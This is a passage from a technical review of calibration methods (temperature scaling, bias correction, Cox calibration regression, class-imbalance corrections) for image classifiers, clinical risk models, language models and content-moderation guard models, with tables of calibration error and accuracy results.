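| Bird species | 200 | 2,897 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | No result | 0.044 | 0.048 |
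| News articles (20 News) | 20 | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.055 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 2 | 872 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already below 0.01. Guo and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that temperature scaling beat all other methods on images. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image combinations and in none of the four text combinations, although it was usually close to the lowest in the rest.

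Matrix scaling failed because it has too many parameters to fit. For 100 classes it has 10,100, twice the number of validation photographs. Vector scaling has only 200, and its fitted slopes were nearly equal, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Scaling all classes by one common factor could therefore correct most of these networks' overconfidence.

Histogram binning beat isotonic regression in 15 of the 19 combinations, even though isotonic regression's steps aren't fixed in advance. But Nixon and colleagues' results suggest that ECE makes histogram binning look better than it is. Both methods also tended to change the top answers and lower accuracy.

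Temperature scaling was also fast. Finding the best temperature took about ten steps of a standard optimiser and a fraction of a second. The comparison assumed that the data a model receives in use resemble the validation data. This is often untrue of language models, because people use the same model for all kinds of questions.

### Language models and unfamiliar questions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* on four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers had trained all four on human preferences between answers, which often makes models overconfident. The test used multiple-choice questions from general, medical and science exams. In the matched setting, the fitting data came from the same collection as the test questions, while in the other setting the test questions came from an unfamiliar domain.

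With matched data, the four models had an ECE between 0.022 and 0.059 after temperature scaling. On unfamiliar questions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of two models and raised that of the other two. The table gives the results on unfamiliar questions, along with those of CALM, the method Jin and colleagues propose instead.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, CALM |
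| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature must have moved confidence either in the wrong direction or too far. It helped for Mistral, but most of the error remained. A user without labeled cases from the new domain can't tell which of these will happen.

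CALM changes the model itself through further training. One part trains the model to give the right answers. The other adjusts a slope and an offset for every token in the vocabulary to spread out the predictions on separate inputs as much as possible. This second part needs no labels and counteracts overconfidence directly, but it isn't designed to make confidence equal accuracy. The first part has to keep the predictions from becoming too flat.

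On unfamiliar questions, CALM lowered the error of all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell by 8.2 points. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably when Jin and colleagues repeated the training. With matched data, temperature scaling had a lower error than CALM on every model (0.056 against 0.253 for Mistral). Temperature scaling also takes less compute and leaves accuracy unchanged, so it is the better first choice for anyone who can label cases like those the model will handle.

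In Jin and colleagues' tests on Mistral, the full version of CALM had an error of 0.082, while a version with one common slope had an error of 0.314. A single factor was apparently not enough for this model on unfamiliar questions, though it had been enough for the image networks of 2017.

Another way to make a temperature more general is to let it depend on the prompt. Lin (2026), in *PACT*, studied a model with 9 billion parameters that answers questions by choosing one letter from a list, and used the temperature

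$$T = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{u}\bigr), \qquad u = a + b\ln C + c\ln\frac{L}{1000}$$

Here C is the number of options and L is the length of the prompt in tokens. The outer function keeps T positive. If b and c are zero, this is ordinary temperature scaling.

Lin trained the model in three ways, with three runs of each, and fitted the three numbers on 226 labelled cases. On 324 test cases, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all nine runs. The three-run average fell from 0.095 to 0.054 for one training method, from 0.108 to 0.079 for another and from 0.143 to 0.103 for the third.

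However, the prompt's effect on the temperature varied between the fitted formulas. The coefficient for the number of options ranged from −1.60 to +2.73, and the one for prompt length from −3.49 to +3.58, so some runs raised the temperature for long prompts while others lowered it. The 226 fitting cases came from only two source families, in pairs that differed by a single fact, so they held less information than 226 independent cases would.

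Lin concludes that the overall level of the temperature probably caused the improvement and that a single temperature is a reasonable default. The nine runs support using some temperature, but they don't show that the prompt-dependent part helped, because there was no comparison with a single fitted temperature.

Letting the temperature differ between prompts also changes which answers look most certain, even when there are only two options. Lin measured the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible number of answers kept. For the main training method, it rose from 3.95% to 4.21%. A user who acted only on confident answers would have been a little worse off, although ECE had improved by about a quarter.

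## Why can a model pass one test and fail the other?

The test for bias correction uses one artificial input, such as "N/A", while the test for confidence calibration uses a population of real cases. A model's output for "N/A" doesn't constrain its outputs for real cases, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

If one outcome is more common than the other, a model that follows the laws of probability can't pass both.

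### What Bayes' rule requires

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients and 100 of them have a certain disease, so the base rate is 10%. A symptom occurs in 75% of the ill patients and 25% of the healthy ones. It is three times as common among the ill, so the evidence ratio is 3 to 1. On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule simply adds the evidence to the base rate:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{ill})}{P(x\mid \text{healthy})}}_{\text{evidence}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{healthy})}}_{\text{base rate}}$$

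Here x is whatever the model knows about the patient. For the symptom, the evidence term is ln 3, or 1.099, and the base-rate term is ln(1/9), or −2.197. They add up to log-odds of −1.099, which correspond to a probability of 25%. Counting patients also gives 25%, because 75 of the 300 patients with the symptom are ill.

A truly neutral input would be equally common among ill and healthy patients. Its evidence ratio would be 1, so its evidence term would be log 1 = 0 and only the base-rate term would remain. A calibrated model should therefore give a neutral input a 10% probability of illness. Bias correction treats that 10% as a response bias and subtracts its log-odds from every score. For a patient with the symptom, this leaves only the evidence term of 1.099, which corresponds to a probability of 75%.

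The corrected model therefore gives a score of 75% to 300 patients, of whom 75 are ill, so the calibrated probability for this clinic is 25%. The 75% would be right if half the patients were ill. The gap between the score and the calibrated probability depends on the base rate. If 1% of patients were ill, the calibrated probability would be 2.9%, but the corrected score would still be 75%.

### Models that pass only one test

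An even base rate removes this conflict, but a model can still fail either test. Suppose the clinic sees 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, and the symptom is as informative as before. The correct probabilities are then 75% with the symptom and 25% without it. The table compares them with the outputs of three faulty models.

| Model | Neutral input | With the symptom | Without the symptom | Remedy |
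| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 50% | 75% | 25% | None needed |
| Log-odds doubled | 50% | 90% | 10% | Temperature of 2 |
| Log-odds raised by 1.099 | 75% | 90% | 50% | Offset of −1.099 |
| Always the base rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | None possible |

The model with doubled log-odds counts all its evidence twice. It gives a neutral input exactly 50%, so bias correction has nothing to subtract. But its answers have 90% confidence and are right 75% of the time, so its ECE is 0.15. No offset can fix this, because an offset that lowered the 90% to 75% would also lower the 10% to 3.6%, further from the correct 25%.

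The model with raised log-odds has the opposite fault. It adjusts correctly for the evidence but is biased towards "ill". Dividing its log-odds by a temperature of 2 would lower its 90% prediction to 75%, but its prediction for patients without the symptom would stay at 50%, because a log-odds of zero divided by any number is still zero. A temperature therefore cannot move the point at which a model switches from one answer to the other.

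The image classifiers that Alexandari and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had both faults. Temperature scaling lowered their ECE from 0.027 to 0.010, and adding an offset for each class lowered it only to 0.009. But log loss fell from 0.299 to 0.292 with temperature scaling alone and to 0.272 with the offsets added, so the offsets accounted for about three quarters of that improvement. ECE probably didn't reflect most of this gain because it measures calibration only for the top answer.

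In the clinic where 10% are ill, a model that always states the base rate, like Dawid's forecaster, gives 10% for every patient and for the neutral input. It is calibrated but fails the neutrality test. Bias correction would change every 10% to 50%, so the model would no longer favour any answer for any patient. In the balanced clinic, the same model passes both tests without correction, so even a model that passes both may provide no information about individual patients.

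### Three meanings of "unbiased"

Researchers who want an unbiased model may want it to give 50% on a neutral input, as in contextual calibration. They may want its outputs to average 50% over a batch of real cases, which is roughly the aim of batch calibration. Or they may want its average output to equal the observed frequency, which a fitted offset guarantees on the data used to fit it.

In the clinic with a 10% base rate, these aims produce three different sets of outputs. All three models in the table give the symptom the correct weight and differ only in their offset.

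| Aim | With the symptom (300 patients) | Without the symptom (700 patients) | Neutral input | Average over all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even on a neutral input | 75% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Even on average | 83% | 36% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Average equals observed frequency | 25% | 3.6% | 10% | 10% |

Most patients don't have the symptom, so a model that gives "ill" and "healthy" equal probability on a neutral input favors "healthy" on average. To raise the average probability of "ill" to 50%, the offset has to multiply the correct odds of "ill" by 15, which makes the model favor "ill" on a neutral input.

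The simple version of batch calibration divides each output by the average, which doesn't quite make the outputs even on average. If Zhou and colleagues' method started from the calibrated outputs in the last row, the average would be the base rate of 10%, and dividing by it would give the first row. In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) tested both this division and a version that repeats the calculation until the average reaches its target. The two had similar error rates on four text datasets, but three of those had nearly even base rates, so the comparison provides little evidence about very lopsided data.

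The last two aims in the table are the same when the base rate is 50%, because the observed frequency is then also 50%. For the first aim to match them, the neutral input must carry no evidence and the model must usually weigh real evidence correctly. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the symptom occurs in 90% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones. A model that doubles the correct log-odds gives a 76% probability of illness for patients with the symptom and 3.8% for those without it. Its output for a neutral input is 50%, but its average output across patients is 54.6%.

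If the evidence is symmetrical, the errors can cancel. In the previous section's table, the model with doubled log-odds is unbiased in all three senses, but it outputs 90% when it should output 75%.

### Telling a shift from overconfidence

Medical statisticians separate these faults with a regression that they credit to a 1958 paper by Cox. It needs cases with known outcomes, and it fits a straight line from the stated probability p̂ to the corrected probability p:

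$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

This is the same line that Platt scaling fits, used here to diagnose miscalibration. A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the predictions are too high, and a positive one means they are too low.

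In the balanced clinic, the model with doubled log-odds has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. The model with raised log-odds has an intercept of −1.099 and a slope of 1. If only 10% of patients are ill, a model that gives a probability of 50% on a neutral input has an intercept of −2.197, the log-odds of the base rate. The slope is undefined for a model that always gives the same probability, since fitting a line requires at least two different predictions.

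*Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), starts with a simpler check called calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average prediction with the observed frequency. A model that passes is "unbiased" in the third sense. To express the result on the log-odds scale, statisticians fit the intercept while holding the slope at 1, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* describes.

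The intercept from this check can differ from the one in the full regression. Doubling the log-odds of the correct probabilities in the 10% clinic turns 25% and 3.6% into 10% and 0.14%. The average prediction is then 3.1%, although 10% of the patients are ill. With the slope held at 1, the intercept is 1.44, which looks like a general shift towards "healthy". When the slope and intercept are both fitted, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5, so the whole error comes from overconfidence. Separating a general shift from overconfidence therefore requires fitting the intercept and slope together.

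Papers follow different conventions, so readers need to check which intercept is reported. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses the intercept from the full regression, while many other medical papers hold the slope at 1. The sign can also be confusing. The page *COX calibration analysis*, from the software package calzone, describes a positive intercept as overconfidence about the outcome. But in the package's own formula, a positive intercept raises the probabilities, so if the slope is near 1, the original probabilities were too low.

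Among cardiac arrest patients in Taiwan, a score that predicts whether the heart will start beating again was off mostly by a shift. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* reports an intercept of +0.71 and a slope of 0.90. An offset of 0.71 roughly doubles the odds, so a stated 20% becomes about 34%. But the slope's confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 1.18, so the data don't rule out substantial overconfidence as well.

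Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that had both faults. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of the patients had the disease. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% had it, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. If patients with and without the disease had been like those at the original centres, the higher base rate would have made the predictions too low, with an intercept of about +0.56. The predictions were too high, so the difference in base rates can't explain the error.

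An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee calibration, because errors can cancel out. Van Calster and colleagues call this result "weak" calibration. Their "moderate" calibration is the same as confidence calibration, and checking it requires a full curve of observed frequencies. They mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve. For small datasets, they consider the intercept and slope acceptable on their own.

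The calibration slope alone is even weaker evidence of calibration, because a model that states 75% when the correct probability is 25% can still have a slope of exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

### A test of the predicted gap

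According to Bayes' rule, a model that assumes an even base rate should have an intercept equal to the log-odds of the true base rate. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction with simulations in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They studied the common practice of balancing training data before fitting a model, so that each outcome makes up half the cases. Researchers do this by discarding common cases or by duplicating or inventing rare ones. Balancing the data should have the same effect on the base-rate term as correcting the bias of a finished model.

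They simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,000 runs of each, and checked the models on 100,000 new cases that had the original base rate.

| Base rate | Log-odds of the base rate | Median intercept after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

The intercepts are close to what Bayes' rule predicts. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting only the intercept brought the balanced models back to almost the same range, with one exception. In that case, the balanced training set had only about 50 cases for 24 predictors.

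Balancing also caused problems that an offset can't fix. Inventing cases, and to a lesser extent duplicating them, often gave slopes below 1. Discarding cases often made the models worse at ranking patients by risk, because it left less training data. None of the balancing methods consistently improved the ranking.

### An offset is a moved cut-off

When a user wants only a yes-or-no decision, an offset and a different cut-off do the same job. If a correction subtracts c from every log-odds score x, the answer is "yes" when

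$$x - c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad x > c$$

The corrected model with the normal 50% cut-off therefore gives the same answers as the original model with its cut-off at log-odds c. In the 10% clinic, c is −2.197, so the original model needs a cut-off of 10% to match it. Both versions flag the same 300 patients, but only the original gives them the correct probability of 25%.

With more than two answers, each pair has its own cut-off. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract the logarithm of each answer's base rate from its score and choose the answer with the highest result. They show that, if the original probabilities are correct, this rule minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class.

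In the clinic example, the calibrated model flags nobody at a 50% cut-off. It classifies 90% of the patients correctly but misses every ill one, so its balanced error is 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 10% reduces its accuracy to 75%. It then misses a quarter of the ill patients and wrongly flags a quarter of the healthy ones, so its balanced error falls to 25%.

The better cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain that a cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each ill patient found. Correcting a calibrated model to an even answer sets the cut-off at the base rate, regardless of those harms. If 1% of the patients were ill, the clinic would be accepting up to 99 false alarms for each ill patient found, whether or not it could handle that many. It is usually better to keep the calibrated probabilities and choose the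 cut-off by weighing the harms.

Someone who wants to neutralise a classifier also has to decide which base rates to remove. The class frequencies in the training data are the obvious choice, but *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the model may have learned different ones, and estimates them from the model's predictions.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared balancing the training data with moving the cut-off, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the women had a malignant tumour. With a 50% cut-off, the standard model trained on the original data correctly identified only 31% of the malignant tumours but 96% of the benign ones. When the researchers either balanced the training data or lowered the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, the models correctly identified 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours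 and 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

But the probabilities were very different. The balanced models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50, close to the −1.44 that Bayes' rule predicts for a base rate of 19.2%. On a measure that weighs the benefit of finding cancers against the harm of false alarms, a doctor who applied a cut-off of 30% or more to the models' inflated probabilities would have done worse than one who treated nobody.

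A shift matters whenever the cut-off comes from outside the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models ranked people about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other selected 206.

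### Is bias correction just a special case of calibration?

Estienne and colleagues make a good case that it is. They regard a language model's probability as a combination of evidence from the text and a preference that the model has before reading it. They divide out this preference and multiply by the base rate expected in the task:

$$\text{adapted probability of } y \;\propto\; P(y \mid x) \times \frac{\text{expected base rate of } y}{\text{model's preference for } y}$$

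Contextual calibration uses the same formula, taking the preference from the input "N/A" and an even base rate as the target. Estienne and colleagues show that fitting only the offsets by log loss, with the slope fixed at 1, gives a formula of the same form. In the notation of Cox's regression, contextual calibration fixes the slope b at 1 and chooses the offset a without labelled cases.

The formula for bias correction is a special case of the formula for confidence calibration. But the corrected outputs are calibrated only if the true base rates are equal, the model weighs the evidence correctly, and its bias on the neutral input matches its bias on real cases.

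Cox's regression can detect an error, but it doesn't always show which condition failed. If the model misjudges the strength of the evidence, the slope differs from 1. Uneven base rates and a bad neutral input both produce a nonzero intercept, so a user needs to know the base rate to tell them apart. For example, if 10% of the cases are positive and the corrected model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.2, the base rate accounts for the whole error, because −2.2 is the log-odds of 10%.

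A user who knows the base rates can use them in the formula instead of the even ones. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes adjusting a classifier to a chosen base rate as an important task in credit risk management. But a model adjusted this way will favour the more common answer on a neutral input, which bias correction was meant to prevent.

Estienne and colleagues tested these variants on GPT-2 XL, an old language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The uncorrected model's log loss was usually close to or worse than that of always stating the base rates. Adapting the model with 600 unlabelled texts, while assuming even base rates, consistently beat the "N/A" method. Using the actual base rates helped further on a set of six types of questions, where the rarest type made up 2% of the cases and the most common 28%. When only 40 texts were used to estimate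 the base rates, assuming even rates usually worked better.

Estienne and colleagues also fitted a slope together with the offsets, using labelled texts. This did consistently better than the other methods, especially on log loss. They attribute the advantage to the labels, but with the slope held at 1, fitting to labelled texts performed the same as using only the actual base rates. The remaining improvement must therefore have come mostly from the slope, which bias correction leaves unchanged.

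## What do experiments find when bias and confidence are both measured?

Bias correction should improve a model's calibration only where a bias towards some answers caused the miscalibration. To test this, researchers have to report both accuracy and calibration error after each correction, and few do.

### Better answers, same overconfidence

In the AnyJev tests, Zhang and colleagues measured bias and confidence in eleven open models on three tasks, with 300 cases per task. Two of the tasks had 20 options each. The third was a yes-no question about whether a text contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack a model. Results for the third task include only eight of the models, because the other three put too much probability on words that weren't options.

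The researchers corrected the bias by averaging over option orders and removing 75% of the batch average. They then fitted one temperature per task on 100 to 500 labelled cases.

| Task | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, bias corrected | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, bias corrected | ECE, temperature added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank customers' requests | 66.5% | 75.2% | 0.251 | 0.223 | 0.088 |
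| Newsgroup topics | 60.9% | 67.5% | 0.276 | 0.285 | 0.099 |
| Detecting prompt injections | 72.0% | 76.2% | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

On the bank requests, the bias corrections lowered ECE by 0.028 and the temperature lowered it by 0.135. On the newsgroup topics, ECE rose slightly even though accuracy also rose. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence would have risen from about 88% to 96%, slightly more than accuracy did.

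These averages have no confidence intervals, because the researchers didn't record the outcomes of individual cases. But the full set of corrections lowered ECE for all eleven models on both 20-option tasks, so the direction of the overall effect is fairly reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of each model's answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, before more than 5% were wrong. Averaged over the models, the full corrections raised this share from 8% to 37% on the bank requests and from 12% to 19% on the newsgroup topics. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share fell from 30.3% to 0.3% on the newsgroup topics, although its ECE fell from 0.242 to 0.096. The measure is fragile, since one mistake among the 19 most confident answers stops the count. Still, a user who wanted to automate only the safest cases would have been worse off with this model after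 the corrections.

With fewer options, there was less bias to remove. On a benchmark with two to six options per question, averaging over option orders raised the pooled accuracy of eight models by 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +1.8. No model's ECE moved by more than 0.016.

### Bias corrections that hurt both measures

The largest AnyJev test had 46,320 decisions, including the yes-no questions with lopsided answers described earlier. The researchers fitted no temperature this time, so the table shows the effects of the bias corrections alone. The last three rows add a correction to the average over option orders.

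| Correction | Accuracy, Qwen3.5-9B | ECE, Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B | ECE, Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.9% | 0.070 | 67.0% | 0.198 |
| Average over option orders | 68.0% | 0.049 | 67.6% | 0.191 |
| Batch average, strength 0.75 | 65.0% | 0.042 | 65.6% | 0.190 |
| Batch average, full strength | 62.2% | 0.057 | 62.8% | 0.206 |
| Neutral inputs, full strength | 59.0% | 0.148 | 59.2% | 0.285 |

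Neutral inputs did badly on both measures. The partial batch correction lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by three points but gave it the lowest ECE in the column. This can happen if confidence falls a little further than accuracy. Anyone choosing a method by ECE alone would have picked it, although the difference of 0.007 is small and has no confidence interval.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) compared a bias correction with methods designed to calibrate confidence. The bias correction, called in-context calibration, hides each example in the prompt in turn and has the model predict its label from the others. It then averages these predictions and subtracts the logarithm of the average from the scores.

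The other methods use the same examples differently. As a model reads the prompt from start to finish, it can predict each example's label before reading that label. This gives a small set of predictions with known answers, which is enough to fit a temperature for that prompt without labelling more examples.

Dhar and colleagues' own method, CalibFormer, replaces the fitted temperature with a small neural network. For each example, the network takes five numbers, including the model's two highest probabilities and whether the model's previous prediction was right, and estimates the chance that the model's current answer is correct. A search then finds the temperature that gives the top answer this confidence. Adjusting the temperature doesn't change which answer ranks first. The team trained the network once, on three models and ten tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other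 tasks.

The table shows the averages over those eight tasks for Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, with randomly chosen examples. ECE is the smooth version. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers, so it can reach 2.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 59.0% | 0.257 | 0.646 |
| In-context calibration (bias correction) | 56.2% | 0.278 | 0.694 |
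| Average over five orders of the examples | 59.8% | 0.214 | 0.612 |
| Temperature fitted to the prompt's examples | 59.0% | 0.091 | 0.575 |
| CalibFormer | 59.0% | 0.072 | 0.560 |

The bias correction raised ECE on six of the eight tasks. The worst result was on sorting requests into 60 types, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 51.1% and ECE rose from 0.212 to 0.289. A prompt with fewer examples than types can't represent them all, so the average probably reflected the choice of examples more than the model's general preferences. Dhar and colleagues also suspect that unrepresentative examples were the cause. The method helped on a task about harmful requests, raising accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% and lowering ECE from 0.465 to 0.430.

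This is weak evidence against bias correction in general. Dhar and colleagues reported the method only for Phi-4-mini, because it was resource-intensive and hadn't shown gains in small trials. They didn't test contextual or batch calibration.

The evidence for CalibFormer is broader. With random examples, it lowered average ECE from 0.122 to 0.045 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.209 to 0.055 on a small Gemma 4 model and from 0.102 to 0.049 on Qwen3.5-9B. It can slightly worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On one set of product reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.049 to 0.054.

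### When a shift does improve confidence

Guard models provide the best evidence that bias correction can help. A guard model classifies a user's prompt or another model's response as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. All nine could classify responses, and six could also classify prompts.

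One study compared contextual calibration with a single space as the neutral input, batch calibration with each whole test set as the batch, and temperature scaling. It fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that temperature for every dataset because most had no separate labelled cases for fitting.

Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, but the results for individual datasets were less favorable. The correction depends on what each model predicts when given only a space. Llama-Guard2 assigns 98.9% probability to "safe", so the correction shifts it towards "unsafe", whereas Aegis-Guard-Defensive assigns only 29.4% and is shifted towards "safe".

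| Prompts | Share unsafe | ECE, Llama-Guard2 | After correction | ECE, Aegis-Guard-Defensive | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 0.159 | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.095 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.137 | 0.394 | 0.302 | 0.156 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 0.268 | 0.153 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.235 | 0.163 |
| Aegis Safety Test | 65% | 0.347 | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.220 |
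| HarmBench | 100% | 0.303 | 0.148 | 0.505 | 0.587 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.265 | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.177 |

The push towards "unsafe" helped on datasets where most prompts were unsafe and hurt where most were safe. The push towards "safe" had roughly the opposite effect. Two of the seven datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so a model that flagged every prompt with full confidence would have an ECE of 0 on them. Without these two datasets, contextual calibration lowers average ECE for only two of the six models.

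In the extreme case of WildGuard, the correction lowered ECE on HarmBench from 0.063 to 0.001 but raised it on OpenAI Moderation from 0.338 to 0.587. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5% when the input was only a space, so the correction must have turned many safe prompts into confident "unsafe" verdicts.

Batch calibration performed poorly on data with imbalanced labels, as it usually does. On HarmBench, where every prompt is unsafe, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.306. Average ECE on prompts rose for all six models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of labels caused the poor results.

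The WildGuardMix prompts are a fairer test because 44% of them are unsafe. Llama-Guard2 missed 43.6% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged only 3.6% of the safe ones, so it did lean towards "safe". In a separate test on these prompts, Liu and colleagues used a temperature fitted on 100 labelled cases from the same collection.

| Guard model | ECE, uncorrected | Contextual calibration, no labels | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 similar cases |
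| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-Guard | 0.286 | 0.209 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.268 | 0.153 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.205 | 0.150 | 0.204 | 0.164 |

For two of the three models, a shift estimated without labels worked better than a temperature fitted with labels. This is consistent with the models' main fault being a bias toward one answer, which no temperature can remove. Liu and colleagues tested the two corrections only separately. They also did not report accuracy after the corrections, so it is unknown how many extra false alarms the corrections cause on safe prompts.

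The benefit didn't carry over to responses, where contextual calibration raised average ECE for seven of the nine models, in one case from 0.114 to 0.333. The temperature from XSTest lowered average ECE for eight. Liu and colleagues think a blank input is a poor guide to the model's preference when the real input is a long prompt followed by a long response.

### Why temperature scaling disappointed in 2023

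Zhang and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about temperature scaling in their earlier study of in-context learning. They often saw accuracy and ECE rise together, as on film reviews. When they added one example to LLaMA-30B's prompt, accuracy rose on all eight tasks and ECE rose on six. On a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 56.1% and ECE from 0.036 to 0.231.

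Even then, this didn't always happen. On news topics, the first example raised accuracy from 37% to 83% and cut ECE from 0.261 to 0.043. Adding more examples often lowered ECE later. On film reviews, it peaked at 0.163 with one example and fell to 0.080 with eight.

They then tried to correct the confidence of a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, with temperature scaling and with scaling-binning, which fits a curve and then averages its outputs within bins. In this version of the test, they fitted each correction separately for the exact prompt being tested. The table shows ECE averaged over prompts with zero to eight examples.

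| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Implication with three answers (CB) | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.099 |

Scaling-binning clearly did best on three of the four tasks. However, the comparison used only expected calibration error (ECE), which favours methods that give many cases the same confidence. The Brier score would have been a fairer measure.

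The 2023 and 2026 results differ less than they appear to. Temperature scaling left errors of about 0.08 to 0.16 in 2023, and the 2026 AnyJev tests ended with errors of about 0.09 to 0.10. The 2026 result looks like a success mainly because the errors started above 0.2.

The type of model probably explains much of the difference in starting points. LLaMA-2-7B was a base model, while the later tests used instruction-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning made LLaMA models more accurate but less well calibrated. If this tuning makes a model too confident almost everywhere, it creates a large, simple error that a single temperature can reduce.

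A base model's error may also have been of a kind that temperature scaling can't fix. With one film review in the prompt, temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.223 to 0.176, even when fitted for that prompt. GPT-3 often repeated the label of a single example, and if LLaMA-2 did the same, correcting the error would have required an offset. The 2023 study didn't test one, so this is a guess.

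Another possible explanation is how temperature scaling was implemented. The pseudocode divides the model's "original output" by the temperature, and it denotes that output with the symbol used for probabilities elsewhere in the paper. If the code also divided probabilities instead of raw scores, it fitted a different curve from ordinary temperature scaling. No experiment has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

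### One temperature for many kinds of question

In 2026, temperature scaling lowered ECE for seven of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the benchmark with two to six options. They fitted one temperature per model across 213 questions of many kinds and always tested on questions left out of the fit. For Granite-3.3-8B, ECE rose from 0.270 to 0.301, though the interval for the change, −0.038 to +0.124, includes zero.

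They suggest that Granite was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Its results on the bank requests fit this explanation. The temperature there only had to suit one kind of question, and the full corrections took the model from 0.293 to 0.052.

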